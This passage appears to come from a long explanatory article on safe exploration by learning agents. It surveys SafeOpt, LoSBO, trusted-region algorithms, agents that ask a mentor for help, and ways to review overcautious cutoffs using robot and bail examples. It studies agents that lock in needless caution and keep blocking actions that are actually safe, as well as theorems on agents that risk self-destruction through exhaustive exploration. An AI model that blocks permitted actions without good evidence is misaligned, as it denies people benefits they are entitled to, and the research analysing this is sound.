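But the budget doesn't limit how bad any single trial can be. Wu and colleagues assume that average rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that outcomes rarely stray far from the average. These assumptions suit website revenue, where a bad trial loses some clicks. They suit a robot moving among people much less well, since a thousand uneventful detours don't seem to entitle the robot to risk running someone over.

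### Should harm to people have a price?

That worry applies to the cost ratio too. If *H* is finite, enough quick deliveries will outweigh an injury. Those who gain are also often not those who get hurt. The robot's operator saves time, while whoever is walking down the aisle bears the risk.

Wei runs into a version of this problem with loans. The lender's potential gain (the interest) and loss (the principal) are fairly clear. The applicant's are harder to measure, since a loan might mean owning a home, and a default might damage their credit for years. No one can know how much is lost each time an applicant is wrongly rejected. A cutoff calculated from gains and losses can therefore look precise while including only those that were easy to count.

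The usual reply is that any cutoff above zero already implies how bad a collision is relative to the value of a short trip. A 5% cutoff treats a collision as 20 times as bad as a short trip is good, and a cutoff of one in a million treats it as a million times as bad. A cutoff of zero would rule out the aisle forever, because no number of collision-free trips brings the estimated risk to exactly zero, and it would probably rule out the detour as well. Leaving the ratio unstated doesn't remove the trade-off, and it makes the ratio harder for others to challenge.

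This reply is right that the trade-off is unavoidable, but it doesn't show that small benefits to many people can justify a serious injury to one. A designer who rejects that justification can set a ceiling on the risk to any one person and use the cost ratio only below it. With a ceiling of 2%, the robot's cutoff would be 2% even though the cost ratio allows 4%, and it would stay at 2% if the short route became ten times as valuable. The designer still has to justify the ceiling, but can base it on the risk people in the building would accept instead of on the value of parcels.

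The objection has more force against trials than against ordinary trips. Wei notes that a lenient start is unfair to later applicants, because early ones get the benefit of the doubt. In the aisle, a lenient start is unfair to the people who walk there during the trial. They face a risk that the designers estimate to be above the cutoff, but they gain nothing from the 41 trips that make up for the trial from the operator's point of view, because the benefit goes to later deliveries.

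Designers can reduce this problem by making the trial less harmful. If the robot drove more slowly, a trip might gain only 0.7, but a collision might cost only 10. The cost-ratio cutoff would then be 7%, and the aisle, with its 5% average risk, would pass without any allowance for learning. But slow trips may reveal little about the risk at full speed.

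## Can an agent safely learn about actions beyond its cutoff?

The robot can learn more about fast trips from slow ones when risk changes slowly with speed. If the designers can set a limit on how quickly risk changes, a good record at one speed also gives an upper bound on the risk at nearby speeds. The robot can then clear a wrongly blocked speed without first driving at it, while keeping the same cutoff.

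### Expanding outwards from a safe start

In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) turned this idea into an algorithm called **SafeOpt**. It looks for the best setting of a machine or treatment while trying only settings that meet a safety threshold, defined as the lowest acceptable reward. The same steps work for a highest acceptable risk, with the signs reversed.

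The search starts from a **seed set**, which contains at least one setting that the designers already know to be safe. After each trial, a statistical model called a Gaussian process gives every setting a range of plausible values, which is narrow near settings with data and wide far from them. SafeOpt also needs a limit *L* on how much the true value can change per unit of distance between two settings. (Mathematicians call a function with such a limit Lipschitz continuous.) A new setting joins the **safe set** if, for some setting already in it,

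pessimistic risk estimate + *L* × distance to the new setting ≤ cutoff.

Suppose the delivery robot has driven down the aisle at 0.8 m/s for long enough to establish that the risk at that speed is at most 1%. Its designers assume that risk changes by at most one percentage point for each 0.1 m/s. The risk is then at most 2% at 0.9 m/s, 3% at 1.0, 4% at 1.1 and 5% at 1.2. All four speeds pass the 5% cutoff, although the robot hasn't tried any of them. A speed of 1.3 m/s fails because its risk could be 6%.

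The robot now tries 1.2 m/s. If it learns that the risk at that speed is at most 2%, the same calculation allows 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5 m/s. If the risk turns out to be 5%, the calculation allows no higher speed and the expansion stops.

Within the safe set, SafeOpt considers settings that might still be the best and "expanders", which are settings where a good result would add at least one neighbour to the safe set. It tries whichever of these has the widest range of plausible values. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), which adapts the method to small drones, notes that the most uncertain settings usually lie at the edge of the safe set, so the search tends to push outwards.

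Sui and colleagues tested whether this deliberate pushing matters. They generated 100 random functions, started searches from 100 different safe points on each, and compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that always picked the most promising setting in the safe set. Both rarely broke the threshold, but the simpler rule found worse solutions on average. It sometimes got stuck because it ignored unrewarding settings at the edge of the safe set, even when trying them would have shown that better settings were safe. A third algorithm with no safety limit found the best solutions but repeatedly broke the threshold.

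SafeOpt was also tested on replayed data from spinal stimulation in rats with spinal cord injuries, where a bad electrode configuration can be painful. It explored a large part of the configurations it could safely reach and seldom picked an unsafe one, but the simpler rule did about as well on this data.

For the robot, the trials would be the slow part. By the rule of three, it would take about 150 collision-free trips to show with 95% confidence that the risk at 1.2 m/s is at most 2%. SafeOpt works much better when each trial gives a graded reading, such as muscle activity or how closely the robot passed a person, than when a trial shows only whether harm happened.

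### Why a dangerous gap stops the search

Suppose joints in the aisle floor make the robot's load sway, and that the swaying is worst at 1.5 m/s and dies away at higher speeds. The true risk is:

| Speed (m/s) | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True risk | 1% | 5% | 8% | 5% | 1% |

Travelling down the aisle at 2.2 m/s is as safe as at 0.8 m/s and makes the delivery much quicker. SafeOpt will never discover this if it starts from 0.8 m/s, however many trips it makes. To classify 2.2 m/s as safe, it would need results from a tested speed below 1.5 m/s that limit the risk at 2.2 m/s to at most 5%. Because 1.5 m/s is closer to the tested speed, the same results would limit the risk there to less than 5%. The true risk at 1.5 m/s is 8%, so no accurate results could establish that limit.

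Measurement error makes the search stop slightly earlier. If the robot can learn each risk only to within half a percentage point, it gets no further than 1.15 m/s.

Sui and colleagues therefore guarantee a setting almost as good as the best one SafeOpt can reach from the seed set, which may not be the best overall. With a probability the designer chooses, SafeOpt finds such a setting after enough trials, and every trial meets the threshold. The number of trials needed grows with the size of the reachable set and roughly quadruples when the permitted error is halved.

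Later versions keep this limit. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) handles other kinds of measurement error, but its proof of optimality again covers only reachable settings. *Reachable Global Optimization in AI Systems* (2026) makes the argument general. If a policy never crosses a barrier and the best option lies beyond it, the policy falls short of that option even if it optimises perfectly on the near side. A search can also stall when there is no barrier. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), on tuning mobile phone networks, notes that a poor starting set combined with a cautious exploration setting may keep the algorithm from ever leaving its first region.

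A second adjustable setting sometimes lets the agent get past the unsafe range. If light loads don't sway, the robot could work its way up to 2.2 m/s with an empty tray and then add weight gradually. The designers could also add a seed on the far side of the range if they have separate evidence that it is safe. *BOATS* (2024), which applies SafeOpt to pressure oscillations driven by heat and sound, says that the problem arises when the starting set misses one of several separate safe regions.

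But to use a seed at 2.2 m/s, the robot must first accelerate through 1.5 m/s. SafeOpt assumes the robot can jump directly from one setting to another. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) drops that assumption and lets the agent visit a state only if it can safely get there and back.

### A successor with simpler assumptions

SafeOpt's guarantee depends on the Gaussian process's ranges containing the true function. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, report that, as far as they know, all earlier implementations replaced the proven ranges with a rule of thumb, usually two standard deviations on either side of the prediction. This voids the guarantee, and in their simulations the true function sometimes fell far outside the range, even in fairly easy cases.

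Even the proven ranges may not keep the agent safe. Their width depends on the RKHS norm, a measure of how complicated the unknown function is. Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to bound this norm from what engineers usually know about a machine. When they gave the algorithm a bound that was too low, it made significantly unsafe choices.

LoSBO instead bases safety on the limit *L* and the largest possible measurement error, which engineers can more easily interpret. Suppose the robot must stay at least 30 cm from people, its distance sensor is never off by more than 5 cm, and the clearance shrinks by at most 10 cm for each extra 0.1 m/s. A reading of 60 cm means a true clearance of at least 55 cm, which leaves 25 cm to spare, so the robot may go up to 0.25 m/s faster. LoSBO still uses the Gaussian process to choose which safe setting to try next, but errors in it can now only waste trials.

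In simulations, LoSBO stayed safe and compared very favourably with other SafeOpt-type algorithms. But the simulations used synthetic functions, and Fiedler and colleagues say that practitioners have to judge case by case whether the two numbers hold. LoSBO also can't work directly from collisions. If the risk of a collision is 4% and the robot records 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, a single reading can be off by 0.96, so no reading could ever show that a new speed is safe.

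### When a single loss can be any size

SafeOpt requires proof that each new setting is safe before trying it. An agent might do better by requiring proof only where a mistake would be very harmful. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study when this is possible for an agent with nobody to ask for help.

In each of *T* rounds, the agent observes a situation described by *n* numbers and chooses between two actions. If it **abstains**, it takes a fallback action that always earns 0. If it **commits**, it follows a policy it learned earlier, which can earn at most 1 but can lose any amount. Abstaining, like the robot's detour, gives the agent no information about the other action.

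One situation is completely familiar, at distance zero, and committing there is worthwhile. The reward for committing changes by at most *L* per unit of distance between situations, so it can fall steadily as situations become less familiar. Liaw and Plaut measure success by regret, the reward lost to wrong choices.

The first impossibility result concerns an agent that always commits in the first round, as many standard algorithms do because they begin by trying everything once. Suppose half of all situations are at distance 2, a quarter at distance 4, an eighth at distance 8 and so on. Each group contributes 1 to the average distance (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, ⅛ × 8), and there are infinitely many groups, so the average is infinite. If the reward for committing is 1 minus *L* times the distance, the expected loss from that one commitment is also infinite, and no later success can make up for it. Abstaining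 for a fixed number of rounds first doesn't help, because the next situation comes from the same distribution.

Real sensors have a limited range, so the expected loss in a real aisle would be finite, but it could still exceed all future earnings from the aisle. The same problem ruled out trial trips when an injury might cost 100,000.

The other result shows that caution can also fail. Suppose every situation is at distance *T*, so a longer run also means stranger situations. Committing always earns 1 in a good world and 1 − *LT*, a large loss, in a bad one. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart until it first commits, so the probability *q* that it ever commits is the same in both. It loses *T* in the good world if it never commits, and at least *LT* − 1 in the bad world if it commits even once.

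With *L* = 1 and 1,000 rounds, the expected regret is therefore at least (1 − *q*) × 1,000 in the good world and *q* × 999 in the bad one. Whatever *q* is, the larger of these is at least 499. This worst-case regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the agent can't guarantee that its average regret per round will approach zero.

An agent that always abstains here is locked in if the world is good, and no better rule could reliably prevent this. This result is much stronger than the 15% lock-in rate in the delivery aisle, because better use of the same information could have lowered that rate.

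### A trusted region divided into bins

Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut found an algorithm that works. It draws a **trusted region** around the familiar situation, with a radius equal to the natural logarithm of *T*. The agent always abstains outside this region. The radius sets the largest loss the designers will accept from a single commitment, because the loss at distance *d* can't exceed *L* × *d*. For *T* = 1,000,000 rounds, the radius is 13.8, so the loss is at most about 13.8 × *L*.

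The algorithm divides the region into small cubes, or **bins**, and keeps a separate average reward for each. It commits whenever a situation falls in a bin unless

average reward so far + margin for chance + margin for variation within the bin < 0.

If that happens, the agent permanently abstains in that bin. A bin with no data has an infinite margin for chance, so the agent always tries it at least once.

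Unlike SafeOpt, which blocks a setting until the evidence shows it is safe, this algorithm allows a situation inside the region until the evidence shows it is harmful. An unlucky start therefore rarely causes lock-in. Liaw and Plaut prove that, with probability at least 1 − 1/*T*, all the averages stay within their margins, in which case every bin the agent gives up is harmful throughout. In a run of a million rounds, the chance of any false block inside the region is therefore at most one in a million.

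The drawback is that the agent keeps committing in harmful bins until it has enough evidence to rule them out. The number of commitments grows roughly with the inverse square of the average loss, so a bin half as harmful takes about four times as long to rule out. The agent may never rule out bins that are barely harmful, but it loses little in them.

Up to a constant factor, the expected regret is at most

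(*L* + σ²) × *T*^((*n*+1)/(*n*+2)) × (ln *T*)^(*n*+1) + *T* × (probability of a situation beyond the region),

where σ measures the noise in the rewards. For any fixed distribution of situations, both parts grow more slowly than *T*, so the average regret per round falls towards zero.

The first part weakens quickly as *n* grows, because the agent has to learn about more bins. The table shows this for a million rounds. Its last column leaves out the logarithm in the formula, so the true figures are worse.

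| Numbers describing a situation (*n*) | Width of a bin | Bins in the trusted region | Extra rounds needed to cut average regret tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 2,800 | 1,000 times as many |
| 2 | 0.032 | 600,000 | 10,000 times as many |
| 3 | 0.063 | 44 million | 100,000 times as many |

With three numbers, the agent has more bins than rounds, so it can't visit most of them. A robot that describes the aisle by its width, the light level, the time of day and the positions of five people uses far too many numbers for the bound to be useful. Liaw and Plaut expect some of this difficulty to be unavoidable, but point out that their algorithm wastes information by not using what it learns in one bin to judge the next.

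The second part covers the situations the agent never learns about. With the distances from the earlier example, 12.5% of situations lie outside the region in a run of a million rounds, and 6.25% in a run of a trillion. The region doesn't grow during a run, so these situations stay blocked even if committing would have been fine. Liaw and Plaut suggest letting the region grow around bins that prove beneficial, which would bring the algorithm closer to SafeOpt.

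### The Heaven or Hell problem

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem behind all these limits, which it calls **Heaven or Hell**. An agent faces two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which or undo its choice. Trying an unknown action risks Hell, but avoiding it risks missing Heaven. No agent can guarantee a good result without some further assumption.

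SafeOpt assumes a safe starting point and a limit on how sharply outcomes differ between similar actions. Liaw and Plaut assume a similar limit, a familiar situation and a harmless fallback. Most learning theory instead assumes that the agent can recover from every mistake, for instance because someone resets it after each attempt.

Another way around the problem is to judge the agent only on what it does after its mistakes. An agent that has entered Hell meets this standard, since all its remaining actions are equally bad. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) show that aiming for even this lenient standard is dangerous.

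An agent is **asymptotically optimal** if, in any world a computer could simulate, its expected future reward eventually approaches the best available from its current position. A theorem about these agents assumes that the true world offers no way to get almost maximal reward forever. Under that assumption, any given event either happens or eventually becomes impossible for the agent to cause. Applied to the agent's own destruction, this means that the agent is either destroyed or becomes so restricted that it can no longer get itself destroyed. For a capable agent in the real world, such restriction would mean losing most of its abilities.

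The proof depends on the agent having to try everything. Suppose it gives up on some course of action after a thousand failures. In some possible world consistent with its experience so far, attempt 1,001 would bring maximal reward forever. The agent is required to do well in that world too, so it can't stop. The same is true after every later failure, so the agent never stops repeating any course of action that it keeps getting the chance to try. If each attempt at one of these has even a 0.1% chance of destroying the agent, the chance that it has been destroyed is 63% after 1,000 attempts and 99.995% after 10,000.

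One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, and accepted that he might be missing out.

The theorem doesn't specify how soon the destruction comes, and an agent with a limited service life doesn't need to be optimal in the infinite long run. The theorem also doesn't apply to an agent that maximises its expected reward given its beliefs. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which a safe action always earns 0.5, while a risky one earns nothing until some unknown date, which may never come, and 1 from then on. The agent starts out believing there is a 50% chance that the date never comes. After one failed attempt at step 100, it raises that chance to 99%. On a scale where always playing safe is worth 0.5, another attempt is worth at most 0.455, so the agent stops exploring, as the perfect planner did after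 its early collision.

### What a mentor adds

An agent can learn about actions beyond its cutoff without trying them by seeing which action a mentor would take. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) models an agent that may ask a mentor in any round. The reward in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities over all rounds. It never sees the probabilities, so it learns only from the mentor's answers.

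The agent also needs to know when a mentor's earlier answer still applies. Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume **local generalisation**: if the mentor used an action in one situation, using it in a similar situation is nearly as safe as asking again, and the possible loss grows in proportion to the distance between the situations.

Even so, their first result is negative. Unless the agent keeps asking the mentor in a substantial share of rounds forever, there are worlds in which it almost certainly causes a catastrophe, although the mentor never would. For example, suppose a million situations are spread evenly over 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, but which one varies at random, so the agent can't use an answer from one section to choose in another. An agent that asks 1,000 times leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored and picks the wrong action in about half of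 the rounds there. If a wrong action causes a catastrophe once in 40,000 times on average, these 450,000 wrong choices leave the agent about one chance in 77,000 of avoiding a catastrophe.

The world in that proof has no pattern to learn. Plaut, Zhu and Russell then assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known family that an ordinary algorithm could learn if mistakes were harmless. To keep mistakes few, their agent gives each policy in the family a weight, lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor, and picks a policy at random according to the weights. To limit the harm from each mistake, it asks the mentor for help unless the current situation is close enough to one in which the mentor chose the action it is about to take.

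As the planned number of rounds grows, the agent's total extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor approaches zero, and so does the share of rounds in which it asks for help. This is possible because the agent sets a stricter standard of similarity for longer runs.

The bound on questions again grows with the number of dimensions. Ignoring constants and other slower-growing factors, the bound for a million rounds is about 100,000 questions if one number describes a situation and about 720,000 if it takes ten. If a human supervisor had to answer questions in 72% of rounds, driving the car themselves might be no more work.

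This agent is only guaranteed to avoid catastrophe, and the delivery robot could do that by staying parked. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extend the guarantee to reward. In worlds with irreversible actions and no resets, their agent earns on average almost as much as the mentor would, while asking the mentor for help less and less often.

But an agent that learns to match its mentor can also copy the mentor's caution. If a supervisor always takes the detour because the aisle looks risky, the robot can take the detour forever and still meet the guarantee. This false block comes from the supervisor, and the robot's data can't reveal it. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues cite earlier work by Kosoy, who showed that an agent can do better than its mentor if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of picking the best one. That result covers only a finite number of situations,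 and it requires the supervisor to use the aisle at least sometimes.

Cohen and colleagues respond to their theorem with an agent called Mentee, which leaves all exploration to a mentor and hands control to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and stops needing help. However, it considers every world that a computer could simulate, so nobody could run it exactly.

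### How the assumptions fail in plants and vehicles

Each guarantee holds only while its assumptions do, and ordinary equipment can break them.

| Method | Main assumptions | A way they can fail |
|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt | Safe starting setting; correct limit on change; correct bound on the function's complexity | A few extra degrees start a runaway reaction in a chemical reactor |
| LoSBO | Correct limit on change; known maximum sensor error | Dirt on a sensor pushes its error past the stated maximum |
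| Liaw and Plaut's algorithm | Situations always come from the same distribution; known limit on change; harmless fallback | A vehicle trained in summer meets its first winter, or stops in a fast lane |
| Asking a mentor | A sufficiently safe mentor who always answers; similar situations call for similar actions | A remote operator loses the connection or answers two seconds too late |
| Mentee | Trustworthy mentor; unlimited computing power | The designers replace the exact calculation with an approximation that has no guarantee |

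Most of these rows include the limit on change, and setting it too high or too low causes problems. Suppose the delivery robot's risk actually rises by two percentage points for each 0.1 m/s above 0.8 m/s, twice as fast as its designers assumed. The rule would still allow 1.2 m/s, putting the risk at no more than 5%, but the true risk would be 9%.

Lock-in can return if the designers cautiously assume that risk rises by four percentage points for each 0.1 m/s. The known 1% risk at 0.8 m/s is still low enough to allow 0.9 m/s. But before trying 1.0 m/s, the robot would have to show that the risk at 0.9 m/s is at most 1%, which takes about 300 collision-free trips. If the true risk at 0.9 m/s is 1.2%, an accurate record will never meet that requirement, and the robot will stay at 0.9 m/s no matter how safe the higher speeds are.

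Equipment also changes, so last year's clean record is weaker evidence that a robot is safe once its brakes have worn. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (2024) therefore adds a further margin for how much the system may have changed. A larger margin makes the safe set harder to expand.

Sometimes the problem is how the system measures similarity. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. A spot of 3 mm and one of 3.1 mm usually carry similar risks of cancer, but if the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, a measure based on size alone would wrongly treat them as alike. They argue that a better description would place the two cases far apart, and that the agent only has to notice when a situation is unfamiliar, which is easier than building the full description, though it must still notice before it acts.

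Fiedler and colleagues suggest taking the limit on change from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. Trials alone can't supply it, because if the robot finds that risk rises slowly between 0.8 and 1.2 m/s, it has learned only that the limit holds in that range. The rule relies on the limit also holding at the next speed up, which the robot hasn't tried.

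## What can existing records say about blocked actions?

A log of past decisions can reveal blocks worth reviewing. One sign is that the robot last tried the action long ago. Another is that most of the risk estimate still comes from the prior. The table shows a log for three blocked aisles. Its last column assumes that the robot's prior matches how risk actually varies across aisles.

| Aisle | Last used | Collisions | Risk estimate | Share of the evidence from the prior | Chance that the true risk is below 5% |
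|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 months ago | 1 in 1 trip | 7.7% | 96% | 36% |
| B | 3 months ago | 2 in 34 trips | 5.1% | 42% | 56% |
| C | Last week | 11 in 214 trips | 5.0% | 10% | 53% |

Of the three blocks, aisle A's is the most likely to be right because its estimate is the furthest above the cutoff, even though aisle A looks the most suspicious. The log shows that this estimate depends almost entirely on the prior. If the prior is wrong, the estimate is wrong too, and nothing in the aisle's own record would reveal the error.

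A third sign is that the robot takes most of its detours in a few situations, such as one aisle at midday. The agent stranded on the slippery bridge left the same kind of pattern in its records. The pattern alone doesn't show that a block is wrong, because the robot may have one bad estimate or the aisle may be full of people at lunchtime.

Checking the accuracy of the estimates also leaves the question open, because the check covers only the cases that the rule allowed. Suppose the rule allows 800 trips, 16 of which end in a collision, and blocks 200. Its decisions were correct for 98% of the trips it allowed. Across all 1,000 trips, they were correct for 98.4% if every blocked trip would have ended in a collision, but for only 78.4% if none would have. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, warn that accuracy measured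 this way may be overstated where it matters most, for instance if people denied bail by a court would not have reoffended.

### Comparing cases at the cutoff

The log holds some evidence about blocked aisles, because cases just above and just below the cutoff are nearly alike. If a robot's first collision in an aisle comes on trip 14, its risk estimate rises to 2 in 39, or 5.1%, and it stops using that aisle. If the first collision in another aisle comes on trip 15, the estimate is 2 in 40, exactly 5%, and the robot keeps using it. The two aisles have almost the same record, so the robot's later trips through the second are good evidence of what would have happened in the first.

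Economists call this comparison a **regression discontinuity design** and have used it to study subjects such as education programmes and elections. In the robot example, suppose a collision is 20 times as bad as a short trip is good. In a large fleet, robots just below the cutoff gain an average of 0.4 per delivery after subtracting the harm from collisions, while those just above it take the detour and gain nothing. This jump of 0.4 estimates the effect of using the aisle at the cutoff. It corresponds to a true risk of 3%, so the cutoff is too strict for these aisles.

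Designers can learn little from the comparison about an aisle with an estimated risk of 7.7%, which may differ from the aisles at the cutoff in ways they can't see. The comparison also needs many cases. In a fleet of 1,000 robots, each in an aisle with a true risk of 1%, only about nine would have their first collision on trip 14 and about nine on trip 15. Including robots further from the cutoff adds data but makes the two groups less alike.

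Lansdell, Triantafillou and Kording (2019), in *Rarely-switching linear bandits*, ask how to improve a cutoff with as few changes as possible, since a hospital can't change its guidelines every week. Their algorithm keeps a range of plausible values for the best cutoff and changes the current cutoff only when it falls outside that range. Suppose the robot's cutoff is 5% and the plausible range is 4% to 9%. The cutoff stays at 5%, even if the best guess is 6.5%. If the range then narrows to 6% to 9%, the algorithm changes the cutoff.

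A conservative version of the algorithm moves the cutoff only to the near edge, 6%. This changes decisions only for aisles with estimates between 5% and 6%, where the evidence already favours using the aisle. Lansdell and colleagues prove that, when two numbers describe each case, such a move reduces the expected loss with high probability under certain conditions. A greedy version moves the cutoff to the best guess instead. This makes it less likely that another change will be needed soon, but gives less assurance that this one is an improvement.

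In simulations with four possible actions and 10,000 rounds, the greedy version changed its policy about five times on average, while an earlier algorithm that also updates only occasionally changed its policy about 250 times. Both new versions earned almost as much reward as a learner that updated constantly. Only about half of the greedy version's changes were improvements, but a larger share of the conservative version's changes were. On data from a study of child care and home visits for 747 infants, with simulated outcomes, both versions found a good policy after about 35 changes.

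These algorithms assume that the reward for each action follows a straight line, and they fit that line to all the cases where someone took the action, not just those near the cutoff. They extend the line to predict the reward in an aisle far above the cutoff, so the prediction will be wrong if risk rises more steeply there. Lansdell and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model may be unreasonable in many settings and suggest fitting the line only near the cutoff as future work.

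Small increases in the cutoff can add up, because each one lets the robot collect data on aisles it used to avoid. But like SafeOpt's search, they stop at a dangerous range of estimates, such as 6% to 7%, even if aisles with estimates of 8% are safe.

### Learning from a rule that never varied

In *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) developed a method for looking further beyond a fixed cutoff. It compares each proposed policy with the existing one. Outcomes are already on record wherever the two would take the same action, and an assumption can limit the unknown outcomes to a range. The method scores each proposal by the worst case in that range, then picks the proposal with the highest score.

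For example, suppose the fleet's records show that aisles with an estimate of 5% have a true risk of at most 2%, and the designers assume that the true risk rises by at most one percentage point for each point on the estimate. Aisles with an estimate of 8% then have a true risk of at most 5%, so the cutoff could safely rise to 8%. If the true risk might rise twice as fast, the cutoff could rise only to 6.5%. If the designers assume no limit on how fast the true risk rises, a collision could be certain in any blocked aisle, so the cutoff stays where it is.

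The existing policy is always one of the candidates, and the records show how well it does. The chosen policy should therefore be at least as good, if the assumption is correct. With limited data, the chosen policy may be worse by up to a sampling error, which shrinks as the data grow, and even this bound holds only with a probability the designer sets.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to the Public Safety Assessment, a set of risk scores that judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, see when they decide whether to require cash bail. One part of it flags arrestees who seem especially likely to commit a violent crime if released. In an earlier draft, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021) list the points behind this flag:

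- **Current violent offence:** two points, or three if the arrestee is 20 or younger.
- **Pending charge:** one point.
- **Any earlier conviction:** one point.
- **Earlier violent convictions:** one point for one or two, and two points for three or more.

Four points or more trigger the flag.

The data came from an experiment with one judge and 1,891 cases. The researchers calculated scores for every case but randomly chose whether to show them to the judge, who saw them in 948 cases. Because the choice was random, the researchers could measure the effect of showing the scores. But the scoring rule never varied, so the judge never saw an assessment that left someone with four points unflagged. To estimate what would happen without those flags, the researchers had to extrapolate from people with three points or fewer.

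Among unflagged arrestees, the estimated effect of showing the scores on violent crime changed by at most 1.6 percentage points from one score to the next. Ben-Michael and colleagues multiplied this figure by a safety factor between 1 and 10 to limit how much the effect could change between adjacent scores. With a factor of 3, the effect of leaving someone with four points unflagged can differ by at most 4.8 percentage points from the effect at three points. Among flagged arrestees, the estimate jumped by 43 percentage points between scores of five and six. The data therefore put almost no limit on what would happen if the rule flagged more people, and in practice the analysis could support only flagging fewer.

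Whether the method changed the existing cutoff depended on how bad a violent crime was considered compared with a flag. If a violent crime was up to 7 times as bad, the cutoff could rise from four points to six even with the largest safety factor, which would remove 95% of the flags. With a safety factor of 3, the method returned to the existing cutoff once a violent crime was 13 times as bad. The case for fewer flags came largely from arrestees with five points. When the judge saw their scores, decisions to require cash bail rose by more than 30 percentage points, but violent crime didn't fall correspondingly.

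That is a large change to base on so little data. Only 109 of the 1,891 cases led to a new violent crime, and the researchers used 80% confidence rather than the usual 95%. They also based their limit on change on the scores they could observe, and the data can't show that it holds for the other scores. When they counted the cost of the judge's bail decisions instead of the cost of the flags, the results were too uncertain to show any reliable improvement.

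The method gave no strong evidence for changing the other parts of the assessment. Two of the scores have six levels each, which leaves too little data to compare the levels. For the bail recommendations, a comparison was possible in only one region, where just three cases combined a cash bail recommendation with a score of 3 for new crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues stress that a lack of strong evidence for change doesn't mean the existing rule is desirable.

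The method can lock in an overcautious cutoff because it keeps the current cutoff wherever the data are uninformative, and the cutoff is often the reason they are uninformative. The paper mentions an alternative, **minimax regret**, which compares each policy with the best possible one instead of the existing one. It therefore counts the loss from keeping an overcautious rule, but it no longer guarantees that a change won't make things worse.

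### Testing several cutoffs at once

If the records include both actions on each side of the cutoff, as in a random trial, designers can compare several new cutoffs directly, but one of them may look good by luck. Suppose 20 candidates are all slightly worse than the current cutoff, and each has a 5% chance of passing a test by accident. If the tests were independent, at least one candidate would pass 64% of the time. In *CSPI-MT*, Cho, Pop and colleagues (2024) simulated a case where the current policy was the best available. Choosing the cutoff with the largest estimated gain led to a worse policy more than 80% of the time.

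Their solution is to split the data at random. The algorithm uses 20% of the cases to select promising cutoffs, starting with the one most likely to pass a test and adding others with larger estimated gains. It then tests the selected cutoffs on the remaining 80%. A cutoff passes only if a pessimistic estimate of its gain over the current policy is above zero. If several pass, the algorithm adopts the one with the largest estimated gain.

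The pessimistic estimates have to be corrected for the number of tests. Neighbouring cutoffs treat most cases identically, so their results tend to rise and fall together, and the correction can be smaller than for independent tests. With enough data, the chance of adopting a worse cutoff stays below a limit the designer chooses. With that limit at 5%, the algorithm found an improvement more than twice as often as an earlier method in two simulations, and about 50% more often on data based on a French experiment with job seekers.

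Sawarni and colleagues add a way to change only part of a policy. Their algorithm uses half of the learning data to find the policy that did best and others that did nearly as well. It pairs the best policy with each of the others, abstaining wherever the two disagree, and uses the other half of the data to choose a pair. The existing rule decides the cases where the algorithm abstains. For example, suppose an 8% cutoff did best and the algorithm chooses to pair it with a 6% cutoff that did nearly as well. Both allow aisles with estimates up to 6%, but they disagree between 6% and 8%. The existing 5% cutoff blocks those aisles, so the new cutoff is effectively 6%.

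A final test on separate data compares the result with the existing rule. In simulations, the algorithm kept the rate of harmful changes at or below 5%. With at least 1,000 cases, it found improvements more often than the alternatives. With 500 or fewer, skipping abstention and testing only the best-looking policy worked better.

Both methods require that either action had some chance of being taken in every kind of case. The delivery robot's log doesn't meet this requirement, because the robot always took the detour when the risk was above the cutoff.

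### How much depends on the unseen outcomes

When people sometimes overrule an algorithm, the records contain the outcomes of some actions it would have blocked. Suppose an algorithm recommends detention for 100 defendants who look alike on paper. Judges release 60 of them anyway, and 6 of those reoffend. Nobody knows what the other 40 would have done, so the number who would have reoffended if all 100 had gone free is between 6 and 46.

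Liu and colleagues test an existing algorithm by assuming that each missing outcome is the one most favorable to the algorithm. Here, that means assuming all 40 detained defendants would have reoffended. Even then, recommending detention would be wrong for 54 of the 100 defendants, while recommending release would be wrong for only 46. Release is therefore the more accurate recommendation, whatever the 40 would have done.

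They prove a more general result for algorithms that affect two groups of people. If an existing algorithm fails their version of this test, there is a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and doesn't widen the gap between the groups' decision rates. This holds whatever the missing outcomes are. The paper is a preliminary draft and doesn't yet apply the test to real data.

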